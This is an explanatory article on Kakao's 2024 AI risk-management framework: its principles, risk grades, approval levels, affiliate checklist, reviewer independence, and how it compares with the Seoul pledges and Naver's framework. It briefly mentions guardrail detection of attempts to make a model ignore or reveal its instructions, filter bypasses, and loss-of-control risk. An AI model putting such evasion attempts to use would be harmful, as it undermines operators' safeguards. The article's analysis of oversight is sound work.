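# Kakao's AI Safety Initiative: the 2024 risk-management framework, its commitments and its record

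## Kakao and its AI ethics rules before October 2024

The Kakao AI Safety Initiative, or Kakao ASI, is the framework by which the South Korean internet company Kakao manages the risks of its artificial intelligence. Kakao made it public in October 2024. A risk-management framework is a standing set of rules and routines for finding out what could go wrong, judging how serious it would be, deciding what to do about it, and settling who has to agree before work goes ahead. This one rests on ethical principles that Kakao first published in January 2018 and has revised several times since. (The short name needs its first word, because "ASI" alone usually stands for artificial superintelligence, which is a different subject.)

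### The company

Kakao's main product is KakaoTalk, a messaging app. Lee (2026), in *Naver, Kakao pivot to platform-based AI agents amid global competition*, reports that it has nearly 50 million users in Korea, a country of about 52 million people. 변 (2026), in *카카오톡, MAU 5500만 첫 돌파…해외로 성장판 넓힌다*, calls it the "national messenger" and says it first reached 50 million monthly users worldwide in early 2018. Kakao published its first rules on algorithms in the same quarter. The company reports income from shopping and gifts inside KakaoTalk and, through its affiliates, from taxis, parking, deliveries and payments. The group also has a bank and a music and webtoon business.

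Many of these services, including taxi calls, ran on algorithms well before chatbots arrived. According to the group's yearly technology ethics report, *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024), the affiliate Kakao Mobility used to offer a ride first to a nearby driver chosen by an AI system, partly on the driver's record of accepting calls. The offer then went to the drivers who could arrive soonest. After repeated requests for a change from taxi operators' associations, the company began in 2024 to phase in a system that uses both methods at once for the first offers. Fairness to drivers and explaining how the system chooses them are the kind of issues Kakao's early rules deal with.

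Kakao also builds AI models under the name Kanana. When it reported its 2025 results, it promised to keep developing the language models (systems that read and produce text) its services need and to bring an assistant called Kanana in KakaoTalk to phones. It also resells other companies' technology. Lee reports that ChatGPT for Kakao had about 13 million sign-ups by the end of June 2026. Kakao closed its separate Kanana app in October 2026 and is now testing an assistant that users call up within KakaoTalk. Its chief executive, Chung Shin-a, has set a goal of 10 million monthly AI users by the end of the year. Kakao is therefore responsible both for how a model behaves and for what happens when a large part of the population gets access to that model in an app it already uses.

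### The Algorithm Ethics Charter and the 2022 committee

Korean companies and public bodies began to issue AI principles after the subject entered public debate in the mid-2010s, as Park, Cho and Lim describe in *A Tough Balancing Act* (2024). Kakao announced its Algorithm Ethics Charter in January 2018 and was the first company in the country to announce such a charter, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Attends 'UN Business and Human Rights Forum'*.

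The English text on Kakao's *AI Ethics* page has eight clauses. Kakao added three of them by amendment: one on technology that includes the whole of society, in August 2019, one on protecting children and young people, in July 2020, and one on privacy, in May 2022. In the five original clauses, Kakao committed to keep its work on algorithms within the ethics of society, to avoid biased results, to handle training data ethically, to let nobody inside or outside the company manipulate an algorithm, and to explain its algorithms so that users could trust them. In the English text, Kakao promises this explanation only "to the extent that it does not compromise corporate competitiveness". That limit probably dates from the original Charter, since the amendments added clauses on other matters.

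The Charter assigns nobody to check whether Kakao follows it. In July 2022, Kakao and seven affiliates set up a joint technology ethics committee with a similar role. Kang, in *Kakao Establishes Korea's First 'Technology Ethics Committee' to Strengthen Social Responsibility*, lists its tasks as improving policy on compliance with AI ethics rules, on risk assessment and on the transparency of algorithms. Lee Chaeyoung, who ran Kakao's technology division, chaired the committee, and its eight members included the chief technology officers of Kakao Games, Kakao Pay and Kakao Entertainment. The reviewers were therefore largely the people responsible for building the technology. A new Human Rights and Technology Ethics Team worked alongside the committee.

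The committee met eleven times in 2023, according to Asia Economy's *Kakao Publishes First Technology Ethics Report*. Kakao later described it as a place where affiliates told one another what they were doing and agreed on a direction. In April 2024, a Group Technology Ethics Subcommittee replaced it and was given the task of setting common policy.

### The Guidelines for Responsible AI

The committee's main product was the Guidelines for Responsible AI, a new set of nine principles that it adopted for the whole group in March 2023. In late 2024, Kakao added a tenth and sorted all ten into three tiers, from general values to matters of practice.

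| Tier | Principle | What Kakao undertakes, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 1. Social ethics | Keep all AI work within society's ethics and pursue human benefit and happiness |
| Upper | 2. Inclusiveness | Seek equal access for all users, whatever their age or disability |
| Upper | 3. Human rights | Aim to respect human rights in developing and using AI, and prepare for cases where AI puts them at risk |
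| Middle | 4. Non-discrimination and non-bias | Guard against discrimination by sex, race, origin or religion |
| Middle | 5. Transparency | Tell users what AI does in a service, why, and with what risks, within a commercial limit |
| Middle | 6. Security, safety and independence | Defend systems and data against attack and misuse, and prepare for malfunctions |
| Middle | 7. Privacy | Protect users' privacy throughout development and use |
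| Middle | 8. User protection | Apply the protections that laws and norms require, and keep checking that they work |
| Middle | 9. Guarding against adverse effects | Accept that AI is imperfect and prepare for social consequences that nobody designed |
| Middle | 10. User autonomy (late 2024) | Try to prevent over-dependence on AI that weakens users' autonomy or endangers them |

The announcements may overstate how much was new in 2023. The Charter already had a clause on each of the three additions Asia Economy lists: ethical data collection and training, vigilance against social bias, and wider explanation of algorithms. In the 2023 text, the separate principles on human rights, user protection and adverse effects are new, while the Charter's dedicated clauses on children and on training data have no direct successor. Kakao still publishes the Charter, and in 2024 Kakao Mobility and another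 affiliate, DKTechin, adopted both documents as their ethical principles.

Kakao's principles are worded more firmly on some subjects than on others, which affects how easily the company can be held to them. In the version on its *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* page, Kakao "strives" for inclusive technology, "aims" to respect human rights, and is "wary" of discrimination. The language is firmer on security, privacy and user protection, where Kakao refers to legal requirements that bind it anyway. The soft wording on discrimination fits a wider pattern. *책임 있는 AI를 위한 기업의 노력과 시사점* (2024), a study by the Korean software policy institute SPRi, found that companies' work on fairness had mostly not gone beyond guidelines, with too little practical action.

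The transparency principle matters because the rest of the evidence on Kakao depends on what the company chooses to publish. Kakao promises to keep users informed of the purpose, use and risks of AI in its services, and to explain these in good faith so far as this does not harm its competitiveness. If Kakao Mobility published every detail of its dispatch formula, for example, rivals could copy it and some drivers would learn to game it. But Kakao sets no test for what counts as harm and names nobody outside the company who could decide, so it alone judges what to withhold. An outsider who asks for a test result and gets none cannot tell whether Kakao is protecting a trade secret or hiding an embarrassing result. The promise also covers only users and does not mention researchers or regulators.

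The ninth principle has an odd English title on the same page, "The boundary of dysfunction". The Korean word *gyeonggye* can mean either "boundary" or "vigilance", and here it clearly means vigilance. In this principle, Kakao accepts that AI may have social effects quite different from those its designers intended, and says it will look for solutions with outside experts where necessary. Of the nine original principles, this one comes closest to risk management because it treats failure as something to prepare for. However, it contains no procedure and does not specify who should look for unintended effects, when they should look, or what should happen if someone finds one.

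Kakao tried to close part of that gap in November 2023 with a self-assessment tool of 63 questions. The questions follow the life cycle of an AI system, from design to daily operation and later updates. Each is also linked to one of the nine principles, so that a developer could check the risks of a given stage and the related principle together. A task force of planners, service staff and developers wrote the tool, and Kakao tested it internally before revising it. Kakao says it wanted to keep the principles from remaining mere declarations. A shortened form became the core checklist that affiliates now complete before launching an AI service. This information comes from Kakao's own account, which is good evidence of what the company asked of its staff and when, but contains no figures on how many services went through the 63 questions or what the answers changed.

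### What changed in 2024

The Charter and the first Guidelines date from a time when most of Kakao's algorithms sorted, matched or recommended. Generative AI, which composes new text or images in reply to a user's prompt, is harder to govern because nobody can list its possible outputs in advance and harm can arise from the conversation itself. Kakao was about to offer generative AI to the public, and The Korea Times (2024) reported in November 2024 that a chat-based service called Kanana would enter closed testing in the first quarter of 2025.

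In April 2024 Kakao created an AI Safety team to identify, assess and respond to risks in its AI services and models. It put the team inside Kanana X, the division in charge of those services. In the same month it joined the AI Alliance, an international network led by IBM and Meta, and became a member of its trust and safety group. In May, around the time of the Seoul summit, it signed a voluntary pledge on responsible AI. According to SPRi, leading companies in general were setting up units to define and assess AI risk.

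The same change in products led to the tenth principle, in which Kakao says it will try to keep people from depending on AI so heavily that they lose autonomy or suffer physical, mental or social harm. Kakao explains that imperfect technology and users' over-dependence were interacting, and that there had been cases in which people's lives were at risk. It had been working since the first half of 2024 on rules for healthier interaction between users and AI. Its English documents translate the Korean term for the principle variously as "user autonomy", "user agency" and "user subjectivity".

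The main text of Kakao's report says the company created the principle in October 2024, but a timeline two pages earlier says it was added to the Guidelines in November. Kakao probably settled the wording in October and published it in November, when it presented the principle at a United Nations forum on business and human rights in Geneva. In its press release on the forum, Kakao (2024) says it consulted the Korean Society of AI Ethics, but Asia Economy names an association for AI law. The ethics society is more likely, because Byun Soon-yong, whom Kakao credits with helping to write the clause, is a professor of ethics education. Byun has since joined the company's outside advisory panel, according to *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics* (Lee, 2026).

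This principle is more demanding than its mild wording suggests. Better engineering may reduce bias or data leaks without making a product less popular, but reducing over-dependence can conflict with Kakao's commercial interests. A company that wants 10 million people to use its AI every month gains from heavy use, at least up to a point, which the principle does not define.

### The conference

Kakao presented the framework at if(kakao) AI 2024, its annual developer conference, where engineers from across the group present their work. Developers from Kakao Entertainment, for instance, explained how they had built a service that uses generative AI to turn webtoons into short previews. Asia Economy's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification* reported the framework's unveiling at the event on 23 October 2024, so the conference was in October, although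 Kakao's yearly report in one place says November. The article attributes the announcement to the company and names no speaker. The yearly report lists Kim Kyung-hoon as leader of the AI Safety team.

The framework Kakao announced was meant to cover the whole AI life cycle, which Asia Economy lists as design, development, testing, deployment, monitoring and updates. It reused the Guidelines of March 2023 for its ethical part and added a repeated cycle of risk management and an approval chain that reaches top management.

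From the same month, the AI Safety team also supplied a guardrail called Safeguard by Kanana. A guardrail is software that filters what passes between the user and the model, for example by stopping an abusive request before it reaches the model or a harmful answer before it reaches the user. Kakao designed Safeguard to consider context and Korea-specific conditions, and adapts it to each new service.

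## What the framework requires and who decides

Kakao ASI consists of ethical principles, a risk management cycle, and a decision-making structure that Kakao calls AI risk governance. Kakao applies them throughout the life of an AI system, from design to updating. The principles describe what developers should care about but include no procedures, so nearly all the requirements for developers are in the cycle and the approvals.

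Kakao filled in much of the detail after the launch. It described the teams and approval levels in its December 2024 technology ethics report. In June 2025, the *2024 Kakao ESG Report* (Kakao, 2025), the company's annual report on its environmental, social and governance work, added risk grades and a rule for holding back a model. BSI Korea, an outside verifier, checked the ESG report at the "moderate" level of an assurance standard, but this check did not cover the safety of any AI system.

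### The risk management cycle

Throughout a system's life, Kakao repeats the cycle of identifying risks, assessing them, and responding. It first identifies risks by their source, calling a risk technical if it arises from the AI and ethical if it arises from people. In the ESG report, Kakao divides each of these categories in two. The descriptions below are Kakao's, and the examples are only illustrations.

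| Source | Type of risk | Kakao's description, in short | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (technical) | Model imperfection | The system produces flawed results | A chatbot invents a refund rule |
| AI (technical) | Uncontrollability | The system behaves unpredictably as it grows more advanced | An assistant that can place orders buys something nobody wanted |
| People (ethical) | Active misuse | Someone deliberately uses the system for an unethical purpose | A user asks for help with a scam message |
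| People (ethical) | Passive negligence | Carelessness or poor management causes harm without any bad intent | A developer leaves customers' names in the training data |

Negligence is the most useful of the four to include because it brings Kakao's own staff under review along with hostile users. When Kakao announced the framework, Asia Economy reported that it covered risks from "negligence or mistakes".

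Dividing risks by source is less tidy in practice. Kakao's example of an AI risk is a model that picks up bias from its training data and then discriminates. The flawed results make this a technical risk, but people chose the data, so it could equally be an ethical one. Over-dependence on a chatbot is even harder to classify, because Kakao attributes it to the interaction between imperfect technology and user behaviour. A reviewer could record such a risk under both headings. The label still matters somewhat, because Kakao says it tailors its assessment to each kind of risk, and a wrong label could lead to the wrong test.

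Kakao says it assesses risks to set priorities, so that it can prepare its responses quickly. It names two tools. Safety benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions, which allow a fair comparison between models or versions of one model. Automated red-teaming uses software to attack a system with hostile requests and find its weak points. Both tools test the AI's behaviour, so they would probably not reveal that a developer had kept personal data for too long. To detect negligence, Kakao therefore has to rely on people answering questions truthfully.

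AI Safety then grades the risk as low, medium or high. Kakao retrains a high-risk model or adds controls, then assesses it again, and releases it only once the risk is medium or low. This is the firmest commitment in the framework, and Kakao's technology ethics report six months earlier did not include it.

The rule's effect depends on where Kakao draws the line between medium and high. Kakao does not define the grades in the ESG report's pages on AI ethics. For instance, it does not say how many harmful answers in a thousand would make a risk high, or whether a rare but grave failure outweighs a common but trivial one. It is also unclear whether Kakao grades each risk or the model as a whole. Three grades also give limited help in setting priorities, because a team with two high risks still has to decide which to deal with first.

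KakaoBank, the group's bank, uses the same risk grades differently. According to Kakao's technology ethics report, the bank grades a model at the planning stage and uses the grade to decide how much control to apply. The requirements for each stage of a model's life are mandatory for medium- and high-risk models and voluntary for low-risk ones. A high-risk model also needs approval from the bank's chief AI governance officer. A model graded high can therefore go into service at KakaoBank, but not under Kakao's own rule. The two sets of grades are not comparable, because the bank seems to grade how much is at stake in a given use, which good engineering does not change, whereas Kakao grades what its tests find.

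How Kakao can respond depends on who made the model. It can retrain its own Kanana models, but probably not the model behind ChatGPT for Kakao, so it would have to rely on controls around that model. One such control is the Safeguard guardrail, which by June 2025 combined three detection models with a banned-word tool. According to Kakao, one model checks for harmful language from the user or the AI, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. Another checks for requests that need legal or ethical care, such as those involving personal data or professional advice. The third checks for attempts to trick the system into ignoring or revealing its instructions.

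The cycle also covers monitoring and updating, so a risk that appears after launch should send the system back through assessment. But the grading rule is about release, and neither those pages of the ESG report nor the technology ethics report contains a rule for suspending a service already in use when its risk rises to high, or a deadline for retesting it.

### The three levels of approval

The AI Safety team, the lowest of the three levels, runs the cycle, passes on the results, keeps researching and monitoring, and updates the framework when it identifies new risks. The ERM Committee reviews and agrees on the results and identifies which matters need an executive decision. Management then gives final approval for deployment.

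Kakao has run the ERM committee since December 2022, before Kakao ASI existed. ERM stands for enterprise risk management, the practice of looking at all of a company's risks together. According to Kakao, the committee holds its regular meeting on the Thursday of the last week of each month, and staff in each part of the company collect and report risks to it. Connecting AI Safety to this committee meant that AI risks would be reported to top management through the same channel as other risks, but also that the people reviewing them would have much else to consider.

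Kakao's wording leaves unclear which decisions reach top management. The ERM Committee chooses what executives need to decide, so some matters presumably never reach them, yet management approves every final deployment. Most likely, every release goes to management for approval, and the committee chooses which problems to raise with it. In December 2024 Kakao described the top level only as "management". In the ESG report it names the chief executive as the person who approves the release, and places the ERM Committee directly under the chief executive.

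Much of the practical work happens before any of this, in the AI Guardians task force. It took over from a policy task force that Kakao set up in 2023, and it brings AI Safety together with staff from privacy, legal affairs, security, external relations and public relations. A team building an AI service asks for a review. AI Safety sends back an opinion and the results of its safety assessment, and the service team makes changes. The two sides can repeat these two steps as often as they need to before AI Safety gives management its final opinion.

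A mixed group like this can catch problems that no benchmark would. A chatbot may answer every test question safely and still collect data without proper consent, and a privacy specialist is more likely to notice that than an engineer. Public relations staff may be quick to see what would upset users, but they could give too little urgency to a harm that affects few people and is unlikely to reach the newspapers.

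Kakao says on its sustainability site that the ESG Committee of the board of directors, which sits above management, reviews and approves non-financial risks. These would seem to include risks from AI. The ESG report lists one item on the AI risk management system among the committee's 2024 meetings, on 12 December, seven weeks after the launch. Kakao classes it as training for the directors, not as a report to them or a matter for a vote. Technology ethics was not among the four issues Kakao ranked as most important that year, although two related issues were: user protection, and privacy and security.

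### The core checklist

The group has a second procedure, the core checklist for safe AI, which also applies to its affiliates. The Group Technology Ethics Subcommittee cut the 63-question self-assessment tool down to seven items it judged basic, so that every service in the group could use it. The subcommittee agreed on the checklist in June 2024, but Kakao's timeline dates it to September, so affiliates probably began using it in the autumn.

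The checklist has four stages: planning and design; data collection and processing; model development and implementation; and operation and monitoring. It covers social ethics and service quality. Kakao mentions bias and transparency as two of the seven items. An affiliate's technology or AI leader fills in the checklist, lawyers review it, the chief executive signs it, and the affiliate sends it to the Subcommittee. Affiliates must do this before launching or updating an AI service.

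Kakao says that the Subcommittee keeps the completed checklists, but not that it can reject one. The decision therefore lies with the affiliate's chief executive. This makes a named, senior person responsible for the answers, which has some value if a service later does harm, but the same person also wants the service to launch. Kakao acknowledges that a completed checklist cannot guarantee that it has blocked every risk.

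Some evidence suggests that affiliates act on the policy. Kakao Entertainment introduced electronic approval for the checklist in September 2024 and requires its services to go through it from the planning stage. Kakao Enterprise, which sells cloud computing and other business software, followed group policy in reviewing a test version of an AI search service in October and a call-centre product in November. Kakao Pay used its own checklist to review an automated stock-information service in February and an insurance tool in October. Kakao reports that these reviews took place but not what they found, so it is hard to tell how strict the reviewers were.

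The Subcommittee is part of the Corporate Alignment Council, which Kakao describes on its *Group* page as its highest consultative body for coordinating interests across the group. In 2024, the Subcommittee's members were the heads of technology ethics at Kakao and nine affiliates. They met monthly to agree on policy, and working-level leaders held a second monthly meeting to turn it into practical steps. The Subcommittee was still meeting monthly at the end of 2025 and had by then added a checklist on protecting children and young people, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2025 Technology Ethics Report'... Develops Youth Protection Checklist* (2025). The checklist draws on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and on a UNICEF method for judging how digital services affect children's rights.

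### How the two procedures fit together

The technology ethics report describes the two procedures separately, but the ESG report connects them. Kakao's guidelines for developing generative AI services require a review by AI Safety before anyone uses or launches one. If only employees will use the tool, the team can go ahead once it has acted on AI Safety's opinion. If the service is for the public, the team must also submit the core checklist and get the ERM Committee's approval. This division is sensible because a mistake in an office tool usually reaches fewer people than one in KakaoTalk.

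In one place Kakao says the checklist goes to the ERM Committee, and in another it says the checklist goes through the lawyers and the chief executive to the Subcommittee. Both may well be true of the same form, but Kakao does not explain whether the chief executive signs it before or after the ERM Committee considers it.

The meaning of "update" matters more, because developers change AI services constantly, in ways that range from rewording an instruction to replacing the model. Kakao could hardly run a chatbot if every change needed the chief executive's signature and discussion at a monthly meeting. So either the committee approves some changes between meetings or small changes skip the procedure. Kakao does not say which, or who decides that a change is small. Some small changes are also risky, since altering a few words in a chatbot's instructions can make it far more likely to answer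 dangerous questions.

Kakao also refers to releasing "models" when it explains the grades but "services" when it explains the review. One model can be used in many products, and a model that is safe enough for suggesting gifts may not be safe enough for talking with a distressed teenager. It would make sense to assess both the model and each service that uses it. Kakao may do so, since the AI Safety team's remit covers both, but the ESG report does not make clear whether each new use of an approved model gets a new grade.

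The two procedures also differ in scope. The AI Safety team reviews Kakao's own services and models. Affiliates such as KakaoBank and Kakao Pay share the principles and the checklist but have their own reviewers, so the AI Safety team has not necessarily reviewed every AI product with Kakao in its name.

### An illustration: one chatbot update

Suppose Kakao has a chatbot that suggests gifts, and its developers want it to remember what a user said in earlier conversations.

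The service team works through the self-check questions in Kakao's guidelines, applies for a review, and meets AI Safety to explain the feature. AI Safety lists what could go wrong: the chatbot may confuse one friend's tastes with another's (model imperfection), someone who borrows the phone may get it to repeat a private conversation (misuse), and the developers may store conversations longer than they need (negligence). Privacy staff ask whether users can delete the chatbot's memory, and the lawyers want to see the consent screen.

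AI Safety then tests the new version. If its automated attacks extract private details often enough to result in a high risk grade, Kakao cannot release the update. The developers might then add a filter, and AI Safety would repeat the tests. If the grade falls to medium, the update can go forward.

Because the public will use the chatbot, the team also completes the core checklist, which goes to the lawyers and then to the chief executive for signature. After the ERM Committee reviews the case, the chief executive approves the update a second time, this time for release, and the Subcommittee files the checklist.

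Two weeks later, someone posts a new trick online that gets past the filter. AI Safety should start the cycle again, but Kakao's two reports contain no rule on whether the memory feature should stay on in the meantime, and they name nobody who must decide.

### How independent the reviewers are

In 2024 the AI Safety team was part of Kanana X, the unit responsible for Kakao's AI services, so the people who graded a product's risk worked for the part of the company that wanted to launch it. Lee Sang-ho, the head of Kanana X, also chaired the Group Technology Ethics Subcommittee, which set ethics policy for the group, and he still chaired it at the end of 2025.

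This arrangement is defensible. Reviewers who work close to developers understand how a feature works and hear about it while it is still easy to change. A separate department might see only the finished product and raise objections after the launch date was fixed. AI Safety also does not make the final decision, since the ERM Committee and the chief executive come after it in the process, and the lawyers and privacy specialists in the AI Guardians task force come from other departments.

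The process is vulnerable because everyone further up depends on AI Safety's findings. A high grade stops a release and a medium grade allows it, so when a launch is near, the easiest way to save the date may be to argue that a borderline risk is only medium. That argument takes place inside the division with the most to gain, and Kakao has not published the boundary between the two grades. The ERM Committee could catch an overly lenient grade, but only if it has enough technical knowledge to question the tests. Neither report shows that AI Safety has a protected way to object if its division's leaders disagree with it.

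The team's other duties add to the problem. AI Safety helps build the Safeguard guardrail and then assesses services that rely on it, so it is partly judging its own work. Kakao also says the team works to improve the public image of Kakao's AI through discussions with the press, civic groups and local governments, which gives it a reason to prefer favorable assessments. None of this shows that anyone has softened a grade, but a careful designer would give these jobs to separate teams.

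KakaoBank separates AI oversight from model development more than Kakao does. Its IT internal audit team runs AI governance, assesses risks, and checks the forms that the model-building teams fill in. Banks are used to this kind of separation. Kakao therefore had a working alternative within its own group.

Kakao may have changed the reporting line since. In its ESG report, it calls AI Safety a dedicated unit and does not mention Kanana X in the framework diagram. The chief executive also mentions a 2025 company reorganisation in a letter. Moving AI Safety out of Kanana X would address part of the objection, but the ERM Committee would still report to the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's growth.

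Two bodies outside this chain have since taken an interest in AI. The Kakao Compliance and Trust Committee, which independently oversees the group's compliance, discussed AI governance with about 30 representatives of affiliates at a workshop in June 2026 (Kim, 2026, *Kakao Compliance Committee Accelerates Efforts to Enhance Compliance Management*). The external advisory panel followed in July, and according to Lee, its advice is meant to inform Kakao's internal AI policy. Such advice can improve the rules, but it is not a vote on whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

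## How the framework compares with the Seoul pledges and Naver's framework

On 22 May 2024, five months before it announced its framework, Kakao promised to put AI risk management in place. It was one of 14 companies that announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge at a side event of the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting on AI. The pledge is a fair standard for judging Kakao ASI because Kakao accepted it voluntarily.

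### Two documents from one summit

The summit produced two sets of company promises. They are easy to confuse, because they came a day apart and eight companies signed both.

Of the Seoul pledges, Kakao signed the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), which covers much more than safety. Its signatories also promise to keep investing in AI, train professionals, work with start-ups and offer services that help vulnerable groups. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, calls it "a voluntary commitment" in The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum*. It has no deadline, and nobody is responsible for judging whether a company has kept it.

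The other document is *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced on 21 May with 16 companies. These commitments are also voluntary, but narrower and more exact. They cover severe risks from frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced models. Naver and Samsung Electronics are among the 16 companies, but Kakao and the other three Korean companies that signed the pledge (KT, SK Telecom and LG AI Research) are not.

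Companies could join later, as the American firm Cisco did with the pledge in August 2024. A copy of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 22 September 2024 still has the original 16 names. In its December 2024 technology ethics report, Kakao lists the pledge, but not the commitments, among its partnerships on responsible AI, so it had probably not joined the commitments by then.

Kakao is linked to the commitments indirectly, through the pledge it signed. The pledge's signatories "recognize" the commitments, along with a United Nations resolution and an international code of conduct, and say they will work towards responsible AI "in line with these initiatives". Kakao has therefore expressed general support for the commitments but has not undertaken to carry them out, so it would be wrong to accuse it of breaking them.

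### Kakao ASI against the pledge

The part of the pledge closest to Kakao ASI is one sentence on internal governance and risk management. The table splits it into five promises and compares each with what Kakao has published. "Met on paper" means Kakao has described a matching rule or routine, which doesn't prove its staff follow it.

| Promise in the pledge | What Kakao has described | Result |
|---|---|---|
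| Put internal governance and risk management policies in place | Ethical principles, a risk management cycle and three levels of approval | Met on paper |
| Identify and evaluate vulnerabilities and risks | Types of risk, benchmarks, automated red-teaming and three risk grades | Met on paper |
| Feed the results of internal evaluations into the model's life cycle | Retraining or extra controls, then reassessment, for a high-risk model before release | Met on paper |
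| Consider the results of outside evaluations, where appropriate | No step for receiving outside results or acting on them | Not shown |
| Monitor and respond to AI safety incidents | Continued monitoring, but no rule for suspending a live service | Partly met |

The third result depends on the release rule, which Kakao did not add until June 2025. At the end of 2024, "partly met" would have been a fairer rating.

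Kakao initially had an excuse for its framework's gap on outside evaluations. The pledge gives an AI safety institute as an example of an outside evaluator, and South Korea's did not open until November 2024, a month after the framework's launch. The pledge's "where appropriate" wording also lets each company decide when an outside result matters. The gap is still important because an outside result would be the best check on a lenient grade from the AI Safety team. The government has since tested a Kakao model, so Kakao now has outside results to consider. It could close the gap by saying who receives them and whether a bad result can raise a model's risk grade.

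Meeting the incident clause takes monitoring and someone who can receive reports of harm, decide how serious they are, and switch a feature off. According to Kakao's ESG report, the KakaoTalk Safety Report covers actual incidents as well as possible risks on its messenger, with data on phishing and on the action taken after users complained. A similar report on Kakao's AI services would be much better evidence of how the company responds to incidents than a diagram of the cycle.

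Other promises in the pledge fall mostly outside Kakao ASI. One is to work, where appropriate, on watermarks or similar ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, a subject Kakao addressed in a 2024 explainer about Karlo, its image generator. Another is to share good practice with governments, universities and other companies, which Kakao does through the AI Alliance.

### Did Kakao write the framework to keep the pledge?

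The timing and content of Kakao's framework both suggest a connection to the Seoul pledge. Kakao signed the pledge in May and in October presented a framework that matches most of the pledge's sentence on risk management. On 26 November, the science ministry held a conference at which the six Korean signatories, including Kakao, reported on how they were carrying out the pledge. According to Asia Economy's *Samsung, Naver, and Others "Will Create Trustworthy AI"... Public-Private Discussions on Safety*, they covered risk management plans, technical research and internal governance. Kakao probably included its risk-management framework, which it had announced five weeks earlier.

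Kakao does not connect the framework to the Seoul pledge in its main accounts of the framework. Asia Economy's report of the launch and Kakao's English description of the framework do not mention the pledge. Kakao's technology ethics report describes the pledge and Kakao ASI in separate places, without stating that one led to the other. The ESG report states that the framework's purpose is to protect users.

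Kakao had reasons to act besides the pledge. It had created the AI Safety team a month earlier, its main domestic rival had published a framework in June, and parliament passed a general AI law in December. The pledge may have influenced the timing or the wording, but Kakao would probably have needed something like Kakao ASI without it. Calling the framework Kakao's fulfilment of the pledge is therefore an inference.

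### Naver's framework

Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine, is the most useful comparison because it works in the same market and signed both documents. It published its AI Safety Framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit (NAVER, 2024). Asia Economy's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* calls the framework the first attempt of its kind in the country.

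Naver's framework starts from two dangers, loss of control and misuse. Naver defines loss of control as AI systems "causing severe disempowerment of the human species", and its main example of misuse is the development of biochemical weapons. Kakao's categories have similar names but also cover much more ordinary events, such as an unwanted order or a scam message. Kakao also includes negligence, which has no separate category in Naver's framework.

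To address the risk of losing control of AI, Naver evaluates frontier AI every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Naver says the amount of computing used in training can serve as an indicator of performance, because larger systems usually perform better. Kakao has published no comparable trigger, so outsiders cannot tell when its next assessment is due.

Naver's timetable also has weaknesses. Measuring the computing used in training could miss gains in capability that come from better data or new tools. The quarterly evaluation should still detect them, but only if the model counts as frontier AI. Naver sets no evaluation cycle for its separate class of hyperscale AI. It says it was the third company in the world to build a hyperscale language model centred on Korean, but does not say in the framework which class its HyperCLOVA X models now belong to.

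For misuse, Naver decides on deployment by asking whether a system has a general or special purpose, and how much it needs safety guardrails:

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until further safety measures are in place |
| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

Under this scheme, Naver could give approved researchers a specialised chemistry model that needed few guardrails. If a public chatbot had the same abilities, Naver would have to restrict them before launch. Kakao's grades include no option to release a model only to authorised users. A limit on who can use a model might count as one of Kakao's "controls", but Kakao does not say so. Neither company gives a test for a high rating, whether of the need for guardrails (Naver) or of risk (Kakao).

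Kakao and Naver have similar approval structures but differ mainly in who makes the final decision. At Naver, staff from different teams discuss risks in the Future AI Center, a working group chooses which issues to raise, and the board or its risk management committee decides. At Kakao, the chief executive decides. Naver's structure keeps the final decision further from the people responsible for growth, but its board sees only the issues the working group raises.

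Naver's framework is more useful against rare and catastrophic risks, while Kakao's is more useful against the everyday failures of a consumer chatbot. Naver deals with ordinary ethical questions partly through a separate advisory process called CHEC, so its safety framework doesn't cover all of its work in this area.

### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments as a test

The commitments are much more demanding than the pledge. Signatories must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. It should be possible to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. If a company cannot bring the risk below the threshold, it must not develop or deploy the model. Each company also had to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France.

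| Commitment | Kakao, which never made it | Naver, which did (June 2024 framework) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for intolerable risk | Not shown: a high grade blocks release, but Kakao does not define "high" | Partly met: names severe risks and blocks some deployments, but has no measurable threshold |
| No development or deployment if the risk stays too high | Partly met: covers release only | Partly met: covers deployment only |
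| A published framework on severe risks | Partly met: an outline, mostly about other risks | Met on paper |

Naver signed the Seoul pledges and published its framework months before the deadline, but the framework still lacked the hardest part, a threshold that an outsider could check. Naver says in the document that it intends to make the framework more concrete.

There are good reasons not to hold Kakao to the commitments in full. The commitments apply only to frontier models, and Kakao's decision to offer ChatGPT alongside its own Kanana models suggests that Kanana does not match the best systems. A model less capable than those anyone can already use adds little to the danger that someone will build a weapon with AI. Elaborate tests for that danger could take staff away from problems Kakao is more likely to face, such as a chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm.

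The size of Kakao's models is only part of the answer. The Seoul commitments define frontier AI relative to the best current models, so the threshold rises as models improve. A company could build a model that outperforms everything available in May 2024 and still fall outside the commitments. Kakao also makes AI available to nearly 50 million people, and the UK and Republic of Korea governments say risk assessments should consider the context of deployment.

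Some parts of the commitments would be useful at any scale. Kakao could publish the line between a medium and a high risk, or give an example of a result that would stop a launch, without having a frontier model. It could set that line for the harms that matter most in its own services. This would require far fewer resources than testing for catastrophic risks, and would let outsiders check whether Kakao follows the strongest rule in Kakao ASI.

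### The safety consortium

In November 2024, Kakao attended the opening of the Korea AI Safety Institute and signed a memorandum of understanding with 24 Korean companies, universities and research bodies. The consortium's members agreed to cooperate on policy research, evaluation and technical development. According to Kakao, their work includes developing and trying out a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing AI risks, the same steps as in Kakao's own cycle.

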